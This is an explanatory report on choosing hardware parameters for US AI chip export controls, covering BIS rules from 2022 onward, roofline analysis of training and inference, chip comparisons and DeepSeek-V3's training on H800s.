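# Choosing Hardware Parameters for AI Chip Export Controls as Bottlenecks Shift

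## How export control parameters work and what limits an AI chip

The United States restricts the sale of its most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China and some other countries. The restrictions date from October 2022, when the government stopped exports to China of any chip as capable as the A100, a processor NVIDIA released in 2020. McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the restrictions are meant to hinder China's ability to develop or run AI models at scale, which takes enormous numbers of such chips working together. The rules mostly set numerical limits on what a chip can do, such as how fast it calculates or reads from memory. A chip that crosses a limit needs a government licence to be shipped to a restricted destination. The government has changed which limits it uses several times since 2022, partly because chip designers adapted their products to each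 version and partly because the work that AI chips do has changed.

### Licences, list entries and review policies

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes these rules and decides on licence applications. Its regulations include the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of goods, software and technology. Each entry has a code, an often technical description of the item and the reasons for controlling it. Advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090. Paragraphs a and b describe the chips, and paragraph c describes high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory dies that sit beside the processor and supply it with data.

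Whether a listed item can be sold depends on which destinations require a licence and how officials judge applications. eCFR's *Regional stability*, the section of the federal regulations that governs 3A090, sets out the licence requirements and the review policy separately. For HBM, it requires a licence for shipments to Macau or any country under a US arms embargo, including China. Officials presume approval if the recipient is a company with its headquarters and parent outside these destinations. Otherwise they presume denial, meaning they refuse unless the applicant can overcome that presumption.

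Under case-by-case review, which falls between those two, officials weigh each application on its facts without a default answer. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved NVIDIA's H200 and comparable or weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions, for exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. The H200 still needs a licence, as it did before the rule, but BIS expected about 100 more applications a year because companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default.

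A numerical limit can determine either whether a chip needs a licence or which review policy applies to the licence application. A "control parameter" is any measurable property that a rule uses for either purpose.

The destinations that require a licence can change while the technical limits stay the same. In June 2026 the text of the regulations still required a licence to send the most powerful chips anywhere in the world, a remnant of the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had said in May 2025 it would not enforce. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule in force since November 19, 2026 formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule. It restored the earlier licence requirements for three groups of countries, including the arms-embargoed group, and extended these requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia,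 Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk that buyers there would divert chips.

### Why regulators use measurable properties

BIS defines controlled chips by measured properties rather than product names, so a rule applies at once to any manufacturer's chip, including chips that nobody has designed yet. Chips with the same name can perform differently. NVIDIA sells one version of its H100 that reads memory at 3.35 terabytes per second and another that reads it at 2 terabytes per second and has about three quarters of the arithmetic speed. A list of names would also miss a new chip until officials noticed it. Other rules depend on the buyer's intended use, but the same chip can serve a civilian or a military model, and an exporter may not know which.

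For an export control to work, the chip property it limits has to track the capability that worries the government. A chip with more of that property should be better at training or running powerful models, and a chip with little of it should be much less useful. That relation can weaken as models and software change. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, made a similar but more general point when BIS announced the January 2026 rule: "Export controls should evolve with changes in technology, while protecting national security."

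Someone also has to be able to check the property. Under the January 2026 rule, BIS requires an independent US laboratory with no financial stake in the sale to test a sample from each shipment before export. The laboratory confirms the chip's total processing performance (TPP, a measure of arithmetic speed that accounts for number format), memory bandwidth, bandwidth to other chips, and in-package memory capacity. An engineer can test all four on a bench, but no laboratory could certify "usefulness for frontier AI," even though that would track the concern more directly.

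The third requirement is that designers should find it hard to get under the limit while keeping most of the chip's value. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes NVIDIA's H20 as a downgraded chip designed specifically to comply with the thresholds then in force. Designers usually cut whatever the rule measures and leave everything else alone. Careful definitions can block some of these workarounds. BIS's January 2026 definition of "total DRAM bandwidth" counts all traffic between the processor and its DRAM, the standard type of working memory, whether or not the two share a package. Any such traffic that does not count as interconnect bandwidth must count as memory bandwidth, so a designer gains nothing by moving the memory or relabelling the connection.

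These requirements can conflict. Peak speeds are easy to check, but they can differ from real performance. McGuire reports that researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found Huawei's Ascend 910C to perform about 60 percent as well as the H100, although its TPP is about 80 percent of the H100's. A benchmark on real models would probably track capability better, but its result would depend on software, which a seller could leave unoptimised for the test and a buyer could improve afterwards.

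### The four resources of an AI chip

Arithmetic speed is the number of calculations a chip can perform each second, usually quoted in trillions of floating-point operations per second (TFLOP/s). Using fewer bits to store each number makes calculations faster but less precise. An H100 peaks at about 989 TFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 with 8-bit numbers. NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, supports formats as short as 8 bits, and the later Blackwell generation supports formats as short as 4.

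Memory capacity determines how much of a model fits on one chip. The chip must hold the model's numerical weights, also called parameters, along with the working data for the requests it is serving. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chip can move this data between its memory and its arithmetic units, and a chip with high capacity can have low bandwidth, or the reverse.

Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. It matters whenever operators split a model over several chips, because the chips must keep passing intermediate results to one another. IFP notes that NVIDIA's NVLink connections join up to 72 Blackwell chips into one fast group, against eight for the H200 as currently sold. How much bandwidth matters depends on the job. NVIDIA's own figures, from a test of a large model answering at high speed, show the H200's use of its arithmetic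 capacity falling by a factor of 3.5 as a cluster grows from 8 to 64 chips with poor networking. Industry experts told IFP that many smaller models see little or no such drop.

### The roofline model

A chip can run short of any of these resources first, and which one it is depends on the task. Engineers commonly estimate this with the roofline model. For any step of work, a chip has to perform some number of operations and move some number of bytes to or from memory. At best it does both at the same time, so the slower of the two sets a minimum duration:

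time ≥ the larger of (operations ÷ peak arithmetic speed) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

The ratio of operations to bytes is the step's arithmetic intensity. Gschwind explains in *AI: It's All About Inference Now* that the roofline model is named for the shape of its graph, which plots achievable speed against intensity. Memory bandwidth forms a sloping line and peak arithmetic speed a flat ceiling, and together they look like a roof. They meet where intensity equals peak speed divided by bandwidth. A step below that intensity is memory-bound, so faster arithmetic units would not help, while a step above it is compute-bound and would not benefit from faster memory.

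An H100 working with 8-bit numbers can perform 1,979 trillion operations per second and fetch 3.35 trillion bytes per second from memory, or about 590 operations for each byte fetched. A step that performs fewer operations per byte leaves some of the arithmetic units idle.

The model gives a lower bound on time because real chips do not sustain their peak rates or perfectly overlap calculation with data movement. When several chips share a language model, a third term also matters, which is the bytes they exchange divided by the interconnect bandwidth. Still, the two-term version explains most of the differences between the stages of a language model's lifecycle.

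### Pretraining, prefill and decode

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Passing one token through the model takes roughly two operations for each weight, a multiplication and an addition. The stages differ mainly in how many tokens the chip can process each time it reads the weights.

In pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of text, the chip processes all the tokens of a sequence in parallel. It uses the weights for thousands of tokens each time it reads them, so arithmetic intensity is high. IFP therefore treats pretraining and other large training runs as typically limited by processing speed. McGuire argues that training also needs high memory bandwidth because it connects so many chips. The roofline model supports IFP's view for most of the arithmetic. McGuire's reason seems to apply more to interconnect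 bandwidth, since chips exchange data over the interconnect.

Inference, which means running a trained model, has two stages with different hardware needs. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, much as it would in training. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on the ones before it. To avoid repeating work, the chip stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for every earlier token in the KV cache. Prefill fills the cache for the prompt, and decode rereads it for each new token.

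In *LLM Inference Unveiled*, Yuan, Shang and colleagues (2024) calculated the difference for Llama-2-7b, a model with 7 billion parameters, on an NVIDIA A6000, assuming one request and 2,048 tokens. The chip's turning point is about 200 operations per byte. During prefill, the layers that multiply tokens by weights performed between 1,024 and 1,215 operations per byte, so they were compute-bound. During decode, the same layers performed one operation per byte, which limited the chip to at most 0.77 trillion operations per second out of a possible 155 trillion, or about half a percent. A few prefill steps, including the one that compares tokens with each other, were also memory-bound.

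Training and inference can each be limited by either arithmetic or bandwidth. Prefill is part of inference, but it is mostly compute-bound. Gschwind points out that reinforcement learning, which developers now use after pretraining to teach models to reason, requires the model to generate its own attempts at problems, and this generation is decode. Reasoning models also produce long chains of intermediate text when in use, which adds more decode. A rule that targets the needs of pretraining will therefore miss part of what now goes into a capable model.

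### A worked example on the H100

A dense model uses every weight for every token. One with 70 billion weights at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes and just fits into an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory.

To generate one token for one user, the chip must read all the weights once. At 3.35 terabytes per second, this takes 70 ÷ 3,350 seconds, or about 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic is two operations for each of 70 billion weights, or 140 billion operations, which take about 0.07 milliseconds at 1,979 trillion operations per second. Reading the weights therefore takes roughly 300 times as long as the arithmetic, and the user gets at most about 48 tokens per second. A chip with twice the arithmetic speed and the same memory would be no faster at this job. An H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but reads 4.8 terabytes per second, would cut the time per token to about 15 milliseconds.

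Prefill on the same chip is limited by computation rather than memory bandwidth. A 2,000-token prompt requires 280 trillion operations, which take at least 141 milliseconds, while the weights still need to be read only once, which takes 21 milliseconds. The H200's extra bandwidth would therefore make prefill almost no faster.

### How batch size and the KV cache move the limit

Operators usually keep the arithmetic units busier during decode by grouping requests from many users into a batch and generating the next token for all of them together, so the chip reads the weights once for the whole batch. In the example, reading the weights still takes 21 milliseconds, but each request adds 0.07 milliseconds of arithmetic. Ignoring the KV cache, the two times are equal at a batch of about 300 requests, and arithmetic speed sets the limit only for larger batches. The threshold is the same with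 16-bit weights, on chips that can hold them, because the longer format doubles the bytes to read and halves the arithmetic speed.

Gschwind notes that waiting to fill a large batch delays some users' requests, so services that promise quick answers cannot always use the most efficient batch size. The batch size needed to become compute-bound also depends on the model's design. Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. Once a batch is varied enough to use all the weights, a model that uses a tenth of them per token needs a batch about ten times as large, or some 3,000 requests, to become compute-bound on an H100.

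Users cannot share the KV cache in the way they share the weights. The cache grows with the length of each conversation, the number of layers in the model, the amount stored per layer and the number of requests in the batch. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers, each storing eight sets of keys and eight of values per token, with 128 numbers per set. At 8 bits per number, each token takes up about 0.16 megabytes.

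On a single H100, the weights leave at most 10 gigabytes for the cache, enough for about 61,000 tokens. Divided among 300 users, that is about 200 tokens each, or a few short paragraphs. The chip will usually run out of memory capacity long before the batch is large enough for arithmetic to become the limit. IFP describes this problem with Llama 2 70B, a model of the same size. NVIDIA reports that the H200 delivers up to twice the H100's inference performance, although the two chips have the same arithmetic speed. Part of the gain comes from higher bandwidth, and part from room for larger batches.

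Adding chips solves the capacity problem but not the bandwidth problem. If the same model is spread over eight H100s and serves 300 users, each with a conversation of 8,000 tokens, the cache comes to about 393 gigabytes, more than five times the size of the weights. The chips have to read all of it for every new token. Reading the cache and weights takes the eight chips at least 17 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes about 3 milliseconds. A larger batch would not close the gap, because each new user adds 1.3 gigabytes to read. Under these assumptions, once conversations exceed roughly 1,500 tokens, no batch size makes decode compute-bound on this hardware.

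Software can move the limit in the other direction. Some newer model designs store fewer or smaller keys and values. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass, so each reading of the weights yields more than one token. Gschwind describes speedups of at least a factor of two as common. Quantization shortens the stored numbers. IFP notes that an H200 cannot calculate with 4-bit numbers but can still store weights in that form and expand them to 8 bits for the arithmetic, which halves the traffic. In the H100 example, that would cut the reading time to about 10 milliseconds and the threshold batch to about 150. All these techniques change how useful a chip is to its owner without changing its measured specifications.

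### The main chips compared

The table lists the four resources for the chips that have mattered most to the US rules. Arithmetic speeds are for 16-bit numbers. The last column is arithmetic speed divided by memory bandwidth, which is the turning point of the roofline. For a dense model with 16-bit weights, it is also roughly the batch size at which decode becomes compute-bound, ignoring the KV cache.

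| Chip | Peak 16-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Memory capacity (GB) | Interconnect (GB/s) | Turning point (operations per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 312 | 2.04 | 80 | 600 | 153 |
| NVIDIA A800 | ~312 | ~2.04 | ~80 | ~400 | ~153 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 989 | 3.35 | 80 | 900 | 295 |
| NVIDIA H800 | ~989 | ~3.35 | ~80 | ~400 | ~295 |
| NVIDIA H20 | ~148 | ~4.0 | ~96 | ~900 | ~37 |
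| NVIDIA H200 | 989 | 4.8 | 141 | 900 | 206 |
| NVIDIA B30A | ~1,125 | ~4.0 | ~144 | not published | ~281 |
| NVIDIA B300 | ~2,250 | ~8.0 | ~288 | ~1,800 | ~281 |
| AMD MI325X | ~1,307 | ~6.0 | ~256 | ~896 | ~218 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | ~750 | ~3.2 | ~128 | ~784 | ~235 |

The rows for the A100, H100 and H200 use NVIDIA's datasheet figures for the SXM versions, which plug into multi-chip servers. A tilde marks a figure that does not come from a manufacturer's datasheet. Some of these figures are derived from ratios and server totals published by IFP and McGuire, and the others are commonly reported values. The B30A row is especially uncertain because the B30A is a proposed chip, which the US government declined to approve for China, and its figures are mostly assumed to be half those of a B300. Huawei has newer chips than the 910C, but on its roadmap the two Ascend 950 models planned for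 2026 had a lower TPP.

Some figures in the table differ from those in sales material. NVIDIA lists the H200 at 1,979 TFLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, twice the figure above, because it includes the speedup from sparsity, a technique that skips calculations when a model's weights contain zeros in a suitable pattern. Most comparisons leave sparsity out. The interconnect column covers only the fast links between AI chips, while the definition that BIS adopted in January 2026 adds up every input and output, including the ordinary connection to the rest of the server. For an H100, that connection adds 128 gigabytes per second.

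The chips rank differently in different columns of the table. The H200 has about 20 percent more memory bandwidth than the B30A but somewhat less arithmetic speed. The H20 reads memory faster than an H100 but has only about 15 percent of the H100's 16-bit arithmetic speed. The ranking also depends on the number format. By IFP's figures, a B300 is six times as fast with 4-bit numbers as the table shows for 16-bit ones, while Hopper chips cannot calculate in 4 bits at all. Industry experts told IFP in late 2025 that AI companies were not yet using that extra speed at scale. A comparison that credited Blackwell with all of it would therefore have overstated its advantage at the time.

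Performance figures for a single chip are also a poor guide to how many chips a buyer can afford. IFP argues that where buyers can network chips in similar ways, performance per dollar matters more than performance per chip, because a buyer can compensate for weaker chips by buying more of them. It estimated that, per dollar, the H200 offered about 70 percent of the B300's 8-bit arithmetic performance and about the same memory bandwidth.

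## October 2022: processing speed combined with interconnect speed

The United States limited computer exports by performance long before it controlled AI chips. Through the 1990s and early 2000s it used composite theoretical performance (CTP), a formula that estimated a whole computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Officials had to keep raising the limits as ordinary computers caught up with them. In March 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration, which later became BIS, let exporters send machines of up to 33,000 MTOPS to a group of countries called Computer Tier 2 without individual licences (*Revisions to License Exception CTP*, 2000). Seven months later the bureau raised the limit to 45,000.

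Raising the limits did not fix the formula. BIS's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains why BIS abandoned it. CTP was hard to calculate, and it treated clusters of cheap, widely available processors as equal to vector supercomputers, specialised machines that apply one instruction to many numbers at once. BIS considered vector machines much more important for national security. CTP also counted operations on short numbers, which ordinary processors had gained for multimedia work, and so overstated those processors' scientific capability by up to a factor of two.

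The replacement was adjusted peak performance, which counts only 64-bit floating-point operations. It multiplies the speed of vector processors by 0.9 and of other processors by 0.3, and expresses the total in weighted teraflops. The limit in 2006 was 0.75 weighted teraflops, which a cluster of ordinary processors reached at 2.5 trillion operations per second and a vector machine at about 0.83 trillion. Officials had also considered formulas that included memory or interconnect bandwidth, but rejected them because the terms were hard to define or the calculation needed more confidential data from manufacturers.

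Adjusted peak performance was a poor fit for AI chips. Most AI work uses numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which the formula ignores. It also describes a whole machine, while a buyer can import chips separately and assemble the machine later. The October 2022 rule therefore set its limit for the individual chip. Some companies commenting on the rule asked which measure applied, since a computer could exceed both limits. BIS answered in its 2023 revision, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, that 3A090 covers the performance of a single chip, while adjusted peak performance covers the total across several.

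### The two conditions

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created entry 3A090. A chip fell under it only if it met both of these conditions:

- its processing speed in trillions of operations per second (TOPS), multiplied by the bit length of the operation, was 4,800 or more
- its aggregate bidirectional transfer rate, over all inputs and outputs, was 600 gigabytes per second or more

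For the first condition, an exporter multiplies the chip's speed by the bit length for every number format the chip supports and keeps the highest result. The bit length is that of the longest input or output. Halving the length of the numbers usually doubles the speed, so multiplying by bit length puts the formats on a common scale. In BIS's example, a chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. The calculation uses the highest speed the manufacturer advertises but leaves out any gain from sparsity.

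The second condition added up traffic in both directions over every connection except those to volatile memory, which loses its contents without power. DRAM is volatile, so memory bandwidth did not count toward the total. The wording also covered any chip that a user could program to reach 600 gigabytes per second, so a removable software limit would not exempt a chip.

Using advertised figures avoided the need for confidential data, which had worried officials in 2006, but the problem of unclear definitions returned. One commenter asked BIS to explain how to calculate the transfer rate over all inputs and outputs, and another pointed out that the rule did not define "operation".

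A chip that met both conditions needed a licence for China, and BIS would presume denial for most applications.

### Why the rule used interconnect speed

Fast links reduce the time that chips in a training cluster spend waiting for one another's results. Fortune (2023) reported that the White House targeted chips with fast links because they are especially suited to networking in data centres and supercomputers. The 2022 rule also explicitly restricted exports of many items for use in Chinese supercomputers. BIS later described a typical supercomputer as thousands of cores working in parallel in one location over a high-speed interconnect.

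Requiring both conditions also kept the control narrow. NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a gaming card that went on sale in October 2022, exceeds the processing-speed threshold of 4,800 but fell outside the control because it has no fast link to other cards. Network switches fell outside it because they move a lot of data but do little arithmetic.

Because the conditions were joined with "and", a designer could escape the control by keeping either number below its threshold, however high the other was. A chip with a transfer rate of 599 gigabytes per second could have any arithmetic speed. The same rule contained a lower tier, 3A991.p, that covered chips with 8 TOPS or more *or* a transfer rate of 150 gigabytes per second or more, so a designer would have to reduce both numbers to avoid it. This tier covered far more products, but BIS applied only anti-terrorism controls to it, which required licences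 for a few destinations such as Iran, Syria and North Korea.

### The A100 and its replacement

NVIDIA's A100 exceeded the limit in the first condition by only 4 percent. Its peak of 312 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers gives 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its 8-bit peak of 624 trillion gives the same result. Its NVLink connections to other chips carry 600 gigabytes per second, which meets the second condition even without the 64 gigabytes per second added by its connection to the server.

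By early November 2022 NVIDIA was offering Chinese customers an alternative, the A800, whose links to other chips ran at 400 gigabytes per second. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*, the other main specifications were identical or nearly identical to the A100's. NVIDIA said the chip met the government's "clear test for reduced export control and cannot be programmed to exceed it" (Euronews, 2022). The second half of the quotation addresses the rule's wording on programmable chips.

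NVIDIA then did the same with the H100, whose arithmetic speed is more than three times the limit. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a hardware paper from DeepSeek, reports that the resulting H800 has NVLink connections of 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. NVIDIA also reduced the chip's 64-bit performance, which matters for scientific simulation but very little for AI, and kept the 16-bit speed the same. In training, Zhao and colleagues measured 432 trillion operations per second per chip, which they give as 43.73 percent of the 16-bit peak. That implies a peak of about 988 trillion, almost the same as the H100's 989 trillion.

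| Chip | Bits × TOPS (limit 4,800) | Transfer rate in GB/s (limit 600) | Controlled in October 2022? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 664 | Yes |
| A800 | ~4,992 | ~464 | No |
| H100 | 15,832 | 1,028 | Yes |
| H800 | ~15,832 | ~528 | No |

The transfer rates in the table add the links between AI chips to the ordinary server connection.

NVIDIA could instead have made an exempt version of the A100 by cutting its arithmetic speed by 4 percent and keeping its links at the full 600 gigabytes per second. For most buyers, that would probably have been the better chip. This option was much less attractive for the H100, which would have had to lose about 70 percent of its arithmetic speed. Slowing the links worked for both chips and would have worked for their successors. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the 16-bit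 speed of NVIDIA's data-centre chips doubled about every 1.4 years. Under the 2022 test, China could have bought each new generation's full arithmetic speed as long as the links stayed slow.

In October 2023 BIS wrote that it had learned of chips outside the limits that offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", and it dropped the interconnect condition. According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, NVIDIA had designed its chips for China around that parameter.

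### DeepSeek-V3 as a test of the judgement

DeepSeek's V3 model, which was trained on 2,048 H800s, is the best public evidence on whether BIS was right. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining used 14.8 trillion tokens and took 180,000 chip-hours per trillion. At that rate, the whole pretraining run took about 54 days. In DeepSeek's own tests, the base model beat Meta's LLaMA-3.1 405B on most benchmarks.

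V3 would seem hard to train on chips with slow links. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. In most layers, a routing step sends each token to 8 of 256 small subnetworks, called experts, and every token also goes through one shared expert. DeepSeek spread each layer's 256 experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so tokens constantly moved between servers. Without optimization, the chips would have spent about as much time communicating as calculating.

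DeepSeek's main remedy was to write a scheduling method, DualPipe, that lets chips calculate and exchange data at the same time. It divides the training data into small batches and pairs the forward pass of one batch with the backward pass of another. The forward pass computes the model's predictions, and the backward pass works out how to adjust the weights. While one batch's tokens travel between chips, each chip calculates for the other batch. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that this can completely overlap the exchange of tokens with calculation, but requires keeping two copies of the model's parameters.

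DeepSeek also reduced traffic between servers. Inside a server, NVLink on the H800 delivers about 160 gigabytes per second in each direction in practice. Between servers, the chips use InfiniBand network cards, which Zhao and colleagues say deliver about 40 gigabytes per second each in practice. The engineers therefore changed the model's routing so that each token could go to experts in at most four servers. A token crosses InfiniBand once for each server, and NVLink then carries it to the right chips inside. Without the limit, a token with eight experts in eight different servers would cross eight times, so the limit halves the worst case. Sending tokens out in 8-bit rather than 16-bit format also halved the outgoing traffic.

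These measures dealt mostly with InfiniBand, which NVIDIA had not slowed down. Each H800 server had eight InfiniBand cards of 400 gigabits per second. Zhao and colleagues describe the cards as compensation for the weaker NVLink, but NVIDIA's own H100 servers have the same number at the same speed. According to the technical report, NVLink could deliver each token to an average of 3.2 experts per server without extra delay. V3 needs only two per server when a token's eight experts are spread evenly over four servers. NVLink therefore had spare capacity for this traffic even at its reduced speed, so the export rule had led NVIDIA to slow a connection that was not the bottleneck.

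### What the slower links cost

The clearest disadvantage was that DeepSeek had to give up tensor parallelism in training, a technique in which several chips share the arithmetic of every layer and combine their partial results before moving on. Zhao and colleagues write that they avoided it because it is inefficient with limited NVLink bandwidth.

To estimate the penalty roughly, suppose the eight chips in a server share each layer of a dense model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and 8,192 numbers passed between layers for each token. The forward and backward arithmetic takes each chip about 0.66 microseconds per token and layer at the 16-bit peak, which is the same for the H100 and H800. With a standard method of combining results, each chip also has to send about 115 kilobytes. This takes 0.25 microseconds over the H100's NVLink, at 450 gigabytes per second in each direction, and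 0.57 microseconds over the H800's, at 200 gigabytes per second. If the arithmetic has to wait for the exchange, the H800 needs about 35 percent more time than the H100.

DeepSeek avoided this penalty by relying on pipeline parallelism, in which different chips hold different layers of the model and pass their results along. The drawback is that some chips sit idle while the first batches move through the pipeline. Zhao and colleagues recorded about 2.1 seconds of this idle time in a 19.9-second training step, or roughly 10 percent.

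DeepSeek also assigned 20 of each H800's 132 streaming multiprocessors, the blocks that contain its arithmetic units, to moving data between chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* acknowledges that this "will limit the computational throughput". It is unclear how much of this loss the slower NVLink caused, because much of the work was forwarding data between InfiniBand and NVLink, which an H100 running the same software would also have to do.

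DeepSeek published no matching run on H100s, so nobody can measure the total penalty directly. The 43.73 percent utilisation is respectable but somewhat flattering, because the paper calculates it against the 16-bit peak, although much of the arithmetic used 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high. V3's low training cost is also limited evidence about the H800, because the model's design lets it train with about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for LLaMA-3.1 405B. Still, the H800 kept all of the H100's 16-bit arithmetic speed, and DeepSeek used a good part of it across 2,000 chips. On this evidence, BIS's phrase "nearly comparable" seems about right.

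The paper's figures for inference show a much larger effect of interconnect speed, though not of the H800's reduced NVLink. Zhao and colleagues calculated how fast V3 could generate text if communication were the only limit. They assumed that each chip holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time. Every token goes to nine experts as about 7,000 numbers, at one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back:

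(1 + 2) bytes × 32 tokens × 9 experts × 7,000 numbers ÷ 50 GB/s ≈ 121 microseconds

Two overlapping batches double this to 242 microseconds per layer. Over 61 layers, that makes 14.8 milliseconds per token, or about 67 tokens per second for each user. The same calculation gives about 1,200 tokens per second for NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, which connects 72 chips at 900 gigabytes per second in each direction. This second figure is theoretical, and real services would fall short of both because they also have to read long KV caches.

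The 50 gigabytes per second in the formula is the speed of an InfiniBand card, so a cluster of H100s with the same cards would have the same ceiling of 67 tokens per second. The comparison shows that slow links can limit decode speed as well as training speed, but the 2022 limit on a chip's total transfer rate did not apply to the InfiniBand link that sets this ceiling.

### The case that interconnect limits large clusters

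Some observers thought from the start that the slower links would matter. ETCentric's *Nvidia Offers Advanced Chip to Clear U.S. Export Control List* reports that Wayne Lam, an analyst at CCS Insight, considered the A800 a significant downgrade for data centres that use thousands of chips.

DeepSeek's experience does not really refute him, because its cluster was small by the standards of the largest developers. Zhao and colleagues note that companies such as Google, Meta and xAI train on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. DeepSeek designed its network for up to 16,384 chips but installed just over 2,000 because of what the paper calls "policy and regulatory constraints".

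DeepSeek's pipeline would have been less efficient with 16,384 chips than it was with 2,048. The chips were busy for about 17.9 seconds of each training step and idle for 2.1. With eight times as many chips sharing the same amount of data, the busy time would fall to about 2.2 seconds. The idle time depends mainly on the length of the pipeline, so it would stay near 2.1 seconds, and the chips would be idle for almost half of every step. DeepSeek could reduce the idle share by processing more data per step, but beyond some point the model would learn less from each token. The usual alternative is a shorter pipeline in which the chips of each server share layers through tensor parallelism, but the H800's slower NVLink makes that technique less efficient.

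DeepSeek was more optimistic about larger models. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* argues that a larger model could still hide nearly all of its expert traffic behind arithmetic, provided that arithmetic and communication grow in proportion. This may well be true of a bigger model on a bigger cluster, but it does not help a developer who wants to use more chips to finish training the same model sooner, because each chip then has less arithmetic to hide the communication behind.

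A limit on interconnect speed therefore burdens a developer with tens of thousands of chips more than it burdens one with two thousand. The US government returned to interconnect bandwidth as a criterion in April 2025. The problem with the 2022 version was that it exempted any chip with slower links, whatever its arithmetic speed, and most Chinese buyers could accept slower links.

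## October 2023: total processing performance and performance density

On October 17, 2023, BIS announced a new version of entry 3A090, effective November 17, that dropped the interconnect condition. A chip's status now depended on its total processing performance (TPP), its TPP per square millimetre of silicon, and whether its maker had designed or marketed it for data centres. The A800 and H800 had kept the arithmetic speed of the chips they replaced, so both now needed a licence for China. SemiAnalysis estimated that NVIDIA had shipped hundreds of thousands of them there, Fierce Electronics reported.

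One passage in the rule contradicts this account, but it looks like a drafting error. In the preamble, which explains the rule, BIS told the commenter who had asked about calculating the transfer rate that it "retains this parameter" in the revised entry. But there is no transfer rate in the new text of 3A090 or in section C.1 of the preamble, which sets out the new thresholds. The measure remains only in the lower tier, 3A991.p, at 150 gigabytes per second. Exporters have to follow the text of the entry, which both the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2023) and CSET read as removing interconnect bandwidth.

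### Total processing performance

The rule defines TPP with a short formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions, that a chip can theoretically perform each second. Each computation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula includes the factor of 2 because chipmakers count the multiplication and the addition separately in their datasheets, so for most AI chips TPP is the advertised speed times the bit length. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

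Total processing performance is nearly the same quantity as in the 2022 rule, and the main threshold is still 4,800. However, BIS now defines an operation, and it bases the bit length on the longest input to the multiplication instead of the longest input or output. Chips often multiply 8-bit numbers but add up the results in a longer format to preserve accuracy. Under the new wording, this clearly counts as an 8-bit operation.

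As in 2022, the exporter uses the highest result over all number formats, based on advertised peak speeds without sparsity.

The exporter also has to add up the TPP of all the processing units on an integrated circuit. The export regulations use "integrated circuit" more broadly than most people do. According to CSET, the term includes separately packaged chips bonded to a common circuit board, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the control by splitting a large processor into small dies or by mounting several small chips together. Two chips with a TPP of 2,500 each count as 5,000 if they are bonded to the same board. Modules that plug into sockets appear to be treated differently, since NVIDIA sold the H20 for servers that hold eight of them, with a combined TPP of almost 19,000.

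### What happens when number formats get shorter

TPP puts all number formats on a common scale, so a chip just under the 4,800 limit can perform about 300 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, or about 1,200 trillion with 4-bit numbers if it supports them.

TPP therefore does not reflect the benefit a developer gets from switching to a shorter format. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic for V3 in 8 bits, which can yield up to twice as many operations as 16-bit training on a chip with the same TPP. A fixed TPP threshold becomes more permissive as developers learn to work with shorter numbers.

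The opposite problem arises when a designer speeds up a short format by more than the usual factor. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that NVIDIA's B300 has 3.54 times the TPP of the H200, which implies a TPP of about 56,000. The B300's 16-bit speed alone would give only about 36,000. The higher figure comes from its 4-bit arithmetic, which is roughly six times as fast as its 16-bit arithmetic rather than the usual four. Because TPP is the highest value across formats, it includes this extra speed even for developers who train entirely in 8 or 16 bits and cannot use it. For them, the B300 has about 2.3 times the usable processing performance of the H200.

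### Performance density

Performance density is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimetres. This area covers every logic die made with non-planar transistors, which rise above the silicon surface instead of lying flat in it. According to CSET, these dies are typically made with 16-nanometre or newer processes.

BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) settles most doubtful cases:

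- The whole logic die counts, including any SRAM, the fast memory built into it.
- If a manufacturer stacks logic dies on top of each other, the area of every level counts.
- HBM does not count, because it is memory and not logic.
- Small dies with planar transistors do not count, even if they sit in the same package.

A larger die area lowers performance density, so excluding planar dies from the area stops a designer from reducing the figure by adding a cheap die from an old production line.

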